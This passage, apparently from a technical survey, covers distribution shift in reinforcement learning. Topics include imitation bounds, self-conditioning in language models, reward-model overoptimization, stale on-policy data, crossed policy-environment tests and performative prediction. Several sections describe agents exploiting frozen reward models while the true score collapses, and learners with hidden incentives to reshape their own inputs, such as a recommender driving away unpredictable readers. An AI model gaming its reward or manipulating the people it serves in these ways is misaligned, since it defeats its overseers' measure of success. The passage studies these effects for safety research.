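If the learner's error rate is ε on the states it visits itself, its expected extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right after it. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so the bound for T = 100 and ε = 0.01 is a single mistake. u is also small if the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps. But on the ledge without a staircase, one wrong action can spoil the rest of the run, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again T²ε.

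The comparison of 100 mistakes with one also assumes that ε is the same in both cases. DAgger's ε refers to the best single policy on all the states collected so far, including awkward ones that the expert would have avoided, so it may well be higher. The guarantee also requires enough rounds of training and a suitable loss function. Its bound includes an added constant and applies to the best policy from those rounds, which may not be the last. DAgger lets the learner leave the expert's states and collects training data wherever it goes, which works only if someone can label those states correctly.

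### Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model's own output makes up most of its state, so an early mistake can alter everything that follows. If a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what came before, it completes t steps without error with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, that probability falls below one half after 69 steps. The error rate may also rise once the text contains errors.

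*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that requires no planning. Each model was given a dictionary of five-letter words with a number for each. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model in the main experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

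To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers that contained a chosen share of mistakes. Even with a perfect history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of mistakes rose. The effect of length nearly disappeared in very large models, but they remained sensitive to mistakes in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this sensitivity self-conditioning, and they also found it in more realistic agent tasks. One possible explanation is that models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another error when the text is full of errors.

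Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which reason at length before each answer, did not have this problem, and their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: RL may have trained the thinking models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, and these models do not see their reasoning from earlier turns. Removing the history from the input also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models.

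The first explanation resembles the argument for DAgger. A model trained only on correct text has little practice at continuing from its own mistakes, while RL on its own answers gives it a lot of that practice. But the experiment does not separate this effect from the effect of hiding old reasoning.

The kind of step also affects whether the model fails. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the model writes down a counter and increases it by one at each step. The counter stays accurate where Sinha and colleagues' running total fails. The paper attributes this difference to the running total also requiring a lookup and a two-digit addition in every turn.

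### When the reward model stays behind

In some systems, the policy changes while the reward model that scores it has learned only from behaviour that people rated earlier. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training the reward model and the agent at the same time, with a person giving feedback throughout. If the feedback stops, the agent can move into states where nobody has checked the reward model's scores.

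In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict which clip the annotator would prefer. New clips came from the agent's latest play, and the full schedule had 6,800 labels. In most experiments, the annotator was a program that judged by the true score, so they could check the reward model closely.

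The researchers then froze the reward model from their most successful run of each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though the reward model was complete from the start. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found behaviour that the reward model scored ever more highly while the true score collapsed. The frozen model had learned from clips of one agent's progress, and the new agent could develop differently.

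When the annotator kept labelling clips during training, any exploit soon appeared in them and the annotator could rate it lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score in this setting, especially with noisy labels, but they found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

### How reward falls as the policy moves away

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to supply the "gold" scores. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, then optimized a policy against each one and recorded how the gold score changed.

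They expressed distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. They tried two ways of optimizing. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The other method was RL. The gold score R followed a different curve for each:

$$R_{bon}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{RL}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

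In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β the later decline, but their values differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Since d is the square root of the KL divergence, the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence that gave the best result. On the RL curve, this happens at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted at n = 60,000.

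They attribute most of the decline to the reward model going out of distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it would learn to reward length, and the policy would then lengthen its answers past the point where length helps. This explanation fits the finding that β was smaller for larger reward models, but the experiment did not test it directly.

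The results also show the limits of KL divergence as a measure of distance. RL reached the same gold score as best-of-n sampling only at a much larger KL divergence, so values can't be compared directly across methods. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can affect the scores a lot. Adding a KL penalty to the RL objective had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. KL divergence from the starting model can also be used to predict forgetting, which is a separate question.

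*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train a policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. The formula for RL also fitted the results of these methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Overoptimization therefore still occurs without a separate reward model, because the policy can still move away from the fixed set of preferences.

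Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a share p of the answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward cannot exceed

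$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Either the policy's distance from its starting point or the information in the data can thus limit improvement. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit, and over-optimization becomes a risk. Because of the logarithm, extra labels also raise the limit set by the data slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37 per cent.

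Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score rose roughly with √(log M), which fitted much better than growth proportional to M or √M. For the smallest reward model, though, they could not distinguish this form from growth proportional to log M. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy and did not train a new one, so the result has yet to be tested on a policy that changes through training.

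### The case for fresh labels

The slow growth applies to comparisons chosen without any knowledge of the rewards. Comparisons between the current policy's answers don't meet this condition, because earlier labels have already guided the policy towards better answers. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work.

Gao and colleagues had estimated its value from their RL formula. If people supply fresh labels and the developers train a new reward model in each of k equal stages, the final gold score should rise by

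$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Ten stages would add 2.3βd. The gain is largest when the policy moves far and the reward model is fragile, which is when old labels are likely to be least useful. However, the derivation assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. The formula must also fail at some point, because it predicts an unlimited gain from dividing the distance into ever more stages.

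Fresh labels correct only some errors. They leave α unchanged, so they do not remove the ordinary noise in a reward model's scores. Their quality also depends on the people who provide them. In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, agents played Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge clearly worse with human labels than with automatic ones. One reason in Montezuma's Revenge was that people penalized the agent for dying, which the game's score does not do.

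Still, the Atari results are good evidence for continuing to label as the policy changes. Developers with a small budget could first have people judge a sample of the current policy's outputs and compare their judgements with the reward model's scores. If agreement is much lower than on the reward model's original data, there is little reason to trust its high scores for new behaviour.

### Stale and mismatched on-policy data

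On-policy training is supposed to avoid a gap between the policy and its data, but in large systems a small gap often remains. One program, the inference engine, generates answers while another updates the model. If generation is slow, some answers come from a version of the model several updates old. Even with identical weights, the two programs may round numbers differently and assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

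Wibowo and colleagues offer a way to separate these cases by distinguishing the policy that an algorithm is optimizing from its implementation, the mechanism that produces the actions. In their scheme, the ordinary updates that make data old do not count as a shift, whereas a mismatched engine looks like a change in implementation. None of the studies they selected for comparison tests such a change.

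Small mismatches between the two programs could matter in long answers because they can accumulate across tokens. If the programs' choices differ by a total variation of 0.001 at each token, the total variation between their distributions of complete answers could be as high as 0.63 over 1,000 tokens. It may be much lower in practice, since a different word often leads to an equivalent answer or to the same final result.

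Stale data have a similar effect at the fork. The agent goes right in 6 per cent of trips in round 90, but in only 1 per cent in round 100. If the algorithm trains the round 100 policy on trips from round 90 as if they were new, the right-hand room appears in the data six times as often as it should. The usual correction is importance weighting, which weights each example by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. A trip to the right then counts as 0.17 of a trip and a trip to the left as 1.05.

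This correction requires the probabilities that the inference engine actually used, because recalculating them with the training program would hide any mismatch between the two. It also cannot add actions that the older policy never took. It multiplies the ratios for all the tokens in an answer, so a consistent difference of 1 per cent per token grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Developers can avoid such extreme weights by correcting each token separately, but this adjusts only for the choice of token, not for the preceding text, which the older policy wrote. The algorithm then evaluates the new policy on the old policy's states, as in a trust-region update, and the error is small only if the two policies are close. Developers who describe their data as on-policy should therefore report how many policy updates have happened since the data were generated and how far the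 token probabilities from the inference engine and the training program differ.

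## Separating shifts the agent caused from shifts that came from outside

When a deployed agent starts to fail more often, its engineers need to know whether the agent or the world has changed, because they can undo a policy update but not a change in the weather. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. They contrast it with the shift that occurs when a crash-prediction program trained on summer data is used on snowy roads, since the program did not cause the snow. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives population ageing as another outside cause.

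Auto-induced shift can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues point out that a good collision alarm is meant to prevent collisions, so they become rarer in its own data. In RL, designers usually want the agent to move towards states with higher rewards.

### Moving through the environment and changing it

The definition covers both shifts the agent causes and shifts that come from outside, which call for different responses. At the fork, the agent turns left more and more often, so its data contain fewer visits to the right room, but the building stays the same. The agent can also change the building, for example if its wheels wear a groove in the left room's floor until it gets stuck there. If a burst pipe floods the left room, the change comes from outside.

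*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) has a formal condition for an environment that changes because of the policy:

$$P_{\pi}(s'\,|\,s,a) \neq P(s'\,|\,s,a)$$

After policy π is deployed, the same action in the same state leads to next states with different probabilities. (The paper also includes changes in the reward.) The groove meets this condition, but turning left more often does not. The paper mainly covers strategic responses, such as when drivers learn that an automated car always gives way and start to cut in front of it.

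Whether the groove in the floor counts as a change in the environment depends on how engineers describe the state. If the state includes the groove's depth, the rule that turns states and actions into next states has not changed, and the agent has reached a state it had not visited before. Engineers who describe the state differently can therefore disagree about whether the environment changed, even if they agree on every fact about the floor.

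Agent-caused and outside changes often occur together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, model the data at time t after the deployment of a model θ as a mixture:

$$D_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,D(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

The distribution map D takes a deployed model to the data distribution it produces. Pₜ is a distribution that the model does not affect, and αₜ is the share of the data drawn from Pₜ. If αₜ is 0.3, for example, 30 per cent of the data comes from Pₜ whichever model is deployed.

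### Five sources of shift

Wibowo and colleagues classify shifts by the part of the interaction that changed. The probability of one step, with state s, observation o, action a, next state s′ and reward r, is a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o|s)\,p(a|s,o)\,p(s'|s,a)\,p(r|s,a,s')$$

A separate mechanism generates each factor, and a distributional shift requires a change in at least one of them. The first mechanism acts only at the start of a run, because every later state comes from the step before. Wibowo and colleagues changed each mechanism in turn in a small simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles:

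| Component | What it determines | Change in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Initial-state distribution | Where a run begins | Starts on the right side instead of the bottom |
| Observation mechanism | What the agent perceives in a given state | View shifted by one cell in both directions |
| Policy implementation | How the trained policy's outputs become actions | Action scores rounded to coarse steps |
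| Transition dynamics | What follows from an action | Obstacles move instead of standing still |
| Reward mechanism | The reward for each outcome | Smaller goal reward and collision penalty, larger cost per move |

The taxonomy classifies the timing of a change separately from its source. The out-of-distribution regime covers changes between training and use, the non-stationary regime covers changes while the agent is still interacting and learning, and a combined regime has both. Changes in trajectories, visit counts and total reward are classified as observed effects rather than sources.

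In the grid experiments, which algorithm did better depended on the source of the shift, so a claim of robustness should specify that source. Each change came after episode 250 of 400. When the obstacles began to move, the success rate of DQN, an algorithm with a replay buffer, fell from 96 per cent before the change to 91 per cent at the end, while PPO's fell from 73 to 40. When the view shifted, DQN fell from 96 to 61 per cent, but PPO, which was still improving, rose from 73 to 90. These are averages over only five runs, and results varied widely between them, but the reversal is large.

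An agent's observations may not reveal the source of a shift. In an example by Wibowo and colleagues, 70 per cent of an agent's runs begin on the left, and its camera works normally. Later, only 30 per cent begin on the left, and the camera produces mirror images. The first image shows "left" 70 per cent of the time in both periods, even though both the starting positions and the camera have changed. The change can be detected only when the agent moves and its motion appears mirrored.

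Different causes can also produce similar changes in the data. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) describes a treatment that doctors give mostly to severely ill patients, who are less likely to recover. If the mix of mild and severe cases changes, the recorded link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as before. If nobody recorded severity, nobody can tell from the records alone that the treatment's effect stayed the same.

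### Policy updates and the safety case

Wibowo and colleagues compare the two situations with the policy's parameters held fixed, so differences that arise only from learning do not count as shifts. By the same principle, they do not count obstacles that move one cell per step as a shift, because the agent's observations change constantly but the rule that generates them stays the same. This choice is sensible because if every policy update were a shift, a learning agent would be in a state of shift throughout training, and the term would no longer help anyone notice an outside change such as a broken camera.

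This choice causes a problem for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a warehouse robot completes 10,000 test trips without a serious accident. Its developers argue in the safety case that the results still apply because no distributional shift has occurred since the tests. Then an update teaches the robot a shortcut over a loading ramp that the tested version never used. The ramp has always been there, and all five components are unchanged. No shift has occurred under the taxonomy's definition, but the 10,000 trips provide no evidence about whether the robot can use the ramp safely.

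Wibowo and colleagues say that a gap between a dataset and the states a learned policy visits is a consequence of learning, and they leave its description to future work. A safety case for a learning agent therefore needs one claim that the five components have not changed since the tests and another that the tests covered the states the current policy reaches. Every policy update puts the second claim in doubt, even in a building where nothing else changes.

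### Crossing policies with environments

If engineers can still run the old policy and the old environment, they can measure how much each change contributed to a rise in failures:

1. Save the old and new policies and switch off learning in both.
2. Prepare the old and new environments, and restore each one after every run so that no run inherits damage from the last.
3. Run each policy in each environment, with the same number of runs and the same definition of failure.
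4. Compare the four failure rates.

Suppose the results for the warehouse robot are as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Old environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 2% | 3% |
| New policy | 5% | 9% |

The new policy alone adds 3 percentage points to the failure rate, and the new environment alone adds 1. If the two effects just added up, the new policy would fail in 6 per cent of runs in the new environment. It fails in 9 per cent, so the other 3 points come from an interaction between the two changes. Perhaps the new policy takes the warehouse ramp, which the old policy seldom does, and the ramp has a new, slippery floor coating.

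Because the policy and environment changes interact, there is no single correct way to divide the total rise of 7 points between them. Counting the policy change first attributes 3 points to the policy and 4 to the environment. Counting the environment change first attributes 6 to the policy and 1 to the environment. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) handles simultaneous changes with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages over all the orders. Here it would attribute 4.5 points to the policy and 2.5 to the environment. These averages are convenient when a report needs one figure for each cause, but the four original rates are more useful for deciding what to do. Based on those rates, restoring the old policy would cut failures from 9 to 3 per cent, whereas restoring the old environment would cut them only to 5.

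The size of the interaction also depends on whether the effects are added or multiplied. The new policy multiplies the failure rate by 2.5 and the new environment multiplies it by 1.5, so multiplying the effects predicts a rate of 7.5 per cent and leaves only 1.5 points unexplained. Engineers also need many runs to measure an interaction, because the errors in all four rates add to its uncertainty. With 1,000 runs for each combination, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so an estimate of 3 points is only just distinguishable from zero. With 100 runs each, the standard error rises to 4.2 points and the estimate is nearly useless.

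### Finding out who changed the environment

The crossed test separates the policy's behaviour from the state of the environment, but it does not show why the environment changed. The robot may have worn the floor smooth itself. Engineers could check by running two copies of the warehouse over the same period, one with the old policy and one with the new, then testing a single policy in both. Outside influences such as the weather would be the same in each copy, so any difference beyond chance would have to come from the policy that had been running there. Lee and Zrnic define a corresponding quantity, the decoupled performative risk, as the expected loss of one model on the data produced by deploying another.

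When there is only one environment to test in, an experimenter can vary the model's behaviour over time. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for programs that sort a stream of cases into two classes. The method divides the range of one input feature into bands, assigns each band a class regardless of the truth, and swaps the classes at set intervals. If a prediction attracts more cases of the same kind, those cases should become more common while their band receives that prediction, and the increase should stop after the swap. A trend with an outside cause should not follow the swaps.

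In simulations, the method reliably detected all but weak feedback, but it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of runs without feedback. It became unreliable when sudden outside changes came more often than the swaps. It also failed on credit-card data in which one class made up only 0.17 per cent of cases. Gower-Winter and colleagues had to add feedback to their real datasets artificially because they knew of none with confirmed feedback. The method also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be hard to justify in fields such as medicine.

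Ordinary drift detectors need no wrong predictions, but they cannot tell shifts the agent caused from shifts that came from outside. Gower-Winter and colleagues tested one that signals drift when the error rate rises, and it missed the feedback in every scenario. In these experiments, the feedback could even make the program's errors rarer.

### When the old environment is gone

Engineers can usually rerun a simulator or a board game, but not last year's traffic or a market before a crash. People who have dealt with the new policy will also remember it, so they may not behave as they did before. Often, though, the old policy can still run in the new environment. In the warehouse example, engineers would then have three of the four rates. Old records give 2 per cent for the old policy, and tests in the new environment give 3 per cent for the old policy and 9 per cent for the new one. They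 could attribute 1 point to the environment under the old policy and 6 points to the policy in the new environment. The interaction would remain unknown, because it depends on how the new policy would have done in the old warehouse.

Importance weighting can recover the missing rate from old records if the old policy sometimes acted as the new one would, but it cannot recover the outcome of an action the old policy never took. For a similar reason, *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) compares a model's errors in two settings only on the kinds of input that occur in both.

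The records do support a range for the missing failure rate. Suppose they show that the new policy would take an unrecorded action at some point in 10 per cent of runs, and that failures in the other 90 per cent would come to 1.8 per cent of all runs. The missing rate is then between 1.8 per cent, if all the runs with an unrecorded action would succeed, and 11.8 per cent, if they would all fail. The interaction could be anything from −3.8 to 6.2 percentage points, so even its direction is uncertain. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), a survey, argues that such bounds are the correct answer when records lack the relevant cases, not a sign that the method is too weak.

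*DOLCE* (2025) describes two ways to get a more definite answer. Analysts can assume that outcomes vary smoothly between similar situations, which narrows the range but is risky if the ramp differs from everything in the records. They can also evaluate a policy closer to the old one, which may give a sound result, but for a different policy from the one in the warehouse.

Records can also fail to show how a model affected the people it rated. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default. If the model always gives the same rating to the same kind of applicant, the lender generally cannot use its records to separate the applicant's original risk from the effect of the rating. Some randomness in the ratings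 solves this problem, provided the lender recorded the ratings and they do not change who applies. Engineers who expect to need such an analysis should therefore log the model's outputs and action probabilities from the start.

### Hidden incentives to cause shift

Training can also reward a learner for changing its inputs. Krueger and colleagues consider a news site that scores its recommendation program on how well the program predicts clicks. The program can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. An incentive to change the inputs is present whenever doing so would raise the score. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to do this more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive without changing how the score is calculated.

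They built two small environments, which they call unit tests, to test which training methods do this. In the first, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number every time lowers this to about 1.25, because it adds 0.25 to the error on the second number and removes the error on the first. The program fails the test if it learns to make a worse prediction in the current round to reduce its error in the next.

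The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current reward by half a point but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The discount factor is zero, so the agent should maximize only its present reward and defect. It fails if it mostly cooperates, because it has learned to improve its own future inputs.

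Learners passed both tests under standard training. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It also randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, and frequent replacement made failure more likely.

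This happens partly because selection can favour learners that gave up reward earlier and have begun to benefit. But failures also occurred when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then favours agents that cooperate now because they probably also cooperated a moment ago, and so tend to receive a better reward. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, can fail in the same way without a population. With the discount factor at zero, 10 of 30 Q-learning agents kept cooperating most of the time, though only from a starting point chosen to favour cooperation. So a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee that an agent will ignore its effect on later inputs.

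Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, at every step if necessary. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the later benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours the learner that gave it up. Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of standard training in both unit tests, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in one setting with ten learners and selection at every step. It also stopped Q-learning agents from settling on cooperation.

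Context swapping did not work in a simulated news site. Showing a topic always increased a reader's interest in it, and readers returned more often if they liked the top article, so some shift was inevitable. The experiment tested whether population-based training would increase it. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift than standard training only when accuracy was above about 60 per cent, which suggests that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive. Swapping made no significant difference to the shift under population-based training, and under standard training it mainly hampered learning. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendations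 in one may be wrong in another.

A variant of the crossed test could still show whether a recommender has made its readers easier to predict. An evaluator could train one fresh prediction model on those readers' clicks and another on clicks from readers of a copy of the site that used a different recommender. If the first model predicts new clicks from its own group clearly more accurately than the second does for its group, some of the original recommender's high score probably comes from the change in its readers.

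## Checking whether the feedback loop settles

The crossed tests compare a system at two points in time but do not show whether further training would keep changing the data. If an agent and its data eventually stop changing, the agent has a single training distribution again, and developers can go back to the standard definition of novelty. If the data never stops changing, any reference distribution developers take from it will go out of date.

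### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a theory of models whose predictions influence the outcomes they predict. A traffic forecast does this when it sends so many drivers down the fastest route that the route becomes congested. The theory starts from the distribution map D, so D(θ) is again the data distribution that a model with parameters θ produces. If ℓ(z;θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is its expected loss on its own data:

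$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

The parameters appear twice because a change to the model alters both its predictions and the data. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

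If developers deploy a stable model, collect new data and retrain, they get the same model back.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues shows that a stable model may not be optimal. Before each toss of a biased coin, a model receives a signal X, either +1 or −1, and gives heads a probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + 0.2X + 0.2θX (both values of 0.2 are illustrative), so the prediction itself makes the predicted outcome more likely. The stable model has θ = 0.25. When X is +1, it gives heads a probability of 75 per cent, and heads comes up 75 per cent of the time. The optimal model has θ = 0.33. When X is +1, it gives heads a probability of 83 per cent, but heads comes up only 77 per cent of the time. Its probabilities are wrong, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its more extreme predictions make the coin easier to predict.

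The optimal model therefore benefits from changing its own inputs, which Krueger and colleagues' unit tests count as a failure. A stable model also influences its data, but retraining does not reward it for doing so.

A stable point can also fall much further short of the best result than it does here. In a pricing example from ICLR Blogposts' *Performative Prediction made practical*, demand for a product falls as its price rises. Retraining treats the latest demand as fixed, so it raises the price as long as anyone is buying. Apart from the ends of the permitted price range, the only stable price is the one at which average demand is zero, because changing the price then has no effect on revenue calculated from the latest data. Revenue at that price is also zero.

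Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is easier to check than optimality. To check stability, developers need data from only one deployment. They can collect the data the deployed model produces, train a fresh model on part of it and compare the two models on the rest. If the fresh model does no better, the deployed one is approximately stable. To establish optimality, they would have to know how every alternative model would do on the data it would itself produce.

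### When repeated retraining converges

The simplest feedback loop is repeated retraining. Developers deploy a model, collect data, fit the best model to those data alone, deploy it and start again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this loop converges under a condition on three quantities:

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' parameters are one unit apart, their data distributions are at most ε apart in earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Unlike total variation and KL divergence, this measure depends on how far apart the outcomes are.
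- The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change.
- The curvature γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards around its minimum. It has nothing to do with the discount factor in RL, which has the same symbol.

If εβ/γ is less than 1, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

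The proof follows the effect of a small change through one round of retraining. If the deployed parameters move by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, this moves its minimum by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round changes the parameters less than the previous round did.

Perdomo and colleagues use a squared-loss example to show that the limit of 1 is exact. The model predicts a single number θ, its loss is (y − θ)², and the outcomes y have a mean of 1 + εθ. The best fit to any set of outcomes is their mean, so each round replaces θ with 1 + εθ. For this loss β and γ are equal, and the condition reduces to ε < 1. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives:

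| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 8.125 |
| Eventually | Converges to 2 | Grows without limit |

With ε = 0.5, the distance to the stable model halves each round. The mean of the data also settles at 2, up from 1 when the model was first deployed. If outcomes vary little around their mean, an outcome of 2 is unusual at the beginning but typical at the end. Once the loop has settled, developers can treat the final distribution as the reference.

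With ε = 1.5, a stable model still exists at θ = −2, but retraining moves θ away from it. Each increase in θ raises the mean of the data by more than that increase, so the next retraining raises θ further. This is self-reinforcing drift, in which each change in the training distribution makes further change in the same direction more likely.

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scored about 18,000 loan applicants, who could adjust three of their ten recorded features to look less risky. Repeated retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly. The researchers also tried taking only one small training step per round. This method converged when applicants responded weakly, even though none of the response strengths tested met its corresponding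 condition. A loop with a high value of εβ/γ should therefore be tested, since it may or may not fail to converge.

### A loop with no stable model

Sensitivity is unbounded if the data jump when the model crosses a threshold. Suppose θ lies between 0 and 1 and the loss is again the squared error. Every outcome is 1 if θ is at most 0.5 and 0 if θ is higher. If θ starts at 0, the data are all ones, so retraining sets θ to 1. The data are then all zeros, so retraining sets θ back to 0, and the cycle repeats forever.

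No single model is stable in this example. A model at or below 0.5 produces only ones, which a model at 1 would fit better. A model above 0.5 produces only zeros, which a model at 0 would fit better. An outcome of 1 therefore makes up all of the data in one round and none in the next, so the choice of reference data matters a great deal. A detector that used only the latest data would alternately classify the same outcome as familiar and new.

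Thresholds are common in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off, so the real chance jumps at the cut-off. An RL agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value has a threshold too. When two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny update can switch the action and change most of the data that follow.

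Farina and Perdomo get around the problem by using mixtures of models. Each time developers deploy, they draw a model at random from a fixed set, and the model they draw affects the data. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces. Its stability gap is how much its average loss exceeds that of the best single model on the same data.

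Not every mixture helps. An even mixture of 0 and 1 copies the alternation, and both models are always wrong:

| Even mixture of | Average loss | Loss of θ = 0.5 on the same data | Stability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.255 | 0.25 | 0.005 |

In both rows, half of the outcomes are ones and half are zeros, so the best single model is 0.5. The mixture of 0.5 and 0.51 is nearly stable because both models are close to that value, but they fall on different sides of the threshold and so produce different outcomes. Moving 0.51 closer to 0.5 can make the gap as small as we like, but never zero, because models at exactly 0.5 produce only ones, and any model above 0.5 has a loss of more than 0.25 on its own data.

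### Learning from the whole record

Farina and Perdomo also showed how to find such mixtures, using the idea of regret from the theory of online learning. In each round t, a learner chooses a model θₜ and then receives a data point zₜ. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight:

$$\mathrm{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta_t)\ -\ \min_{\theta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(z_t;\theta)$$

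A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round falls towards zero whatever data it receives. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has this property for convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum. Refitting the model to all the data so far also has it if the loss is convex and curved everywhere.

The theorem applies when developers run any deterministic no-regret algorithm with a bounded loss and then mix all T of its models in equal shares. The mixture's expected stability gap is then at most Regret_T/T. This result requires no assumption about the distribution map, so it covers thresholds and strong feedback.

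Regret compares losses on the data points that actually came up, whereas the stability gap compares expected losses. The proof can connect the two because the algorithm commits to θₜ before zₜ is drawn from D(θₜ). The data point is therefore a fair sample from that distribution, however the distribution depends on the model. The differences between actual and expected losses then behave like winnings from a series of fair bets, which average zero, so only the average regret remains.

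In the threshold example, refitting to all the data so far produces the models 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. Mixing the first 100 of them in equal shares gives a stability gap of 0.025, below the theorem's limit of 0.056. Training on only the latest data would keep the models alternating between 0 and 1. So the choice between recent data and all the data affects how the loop behaves, as well as which inputs count as familiar.

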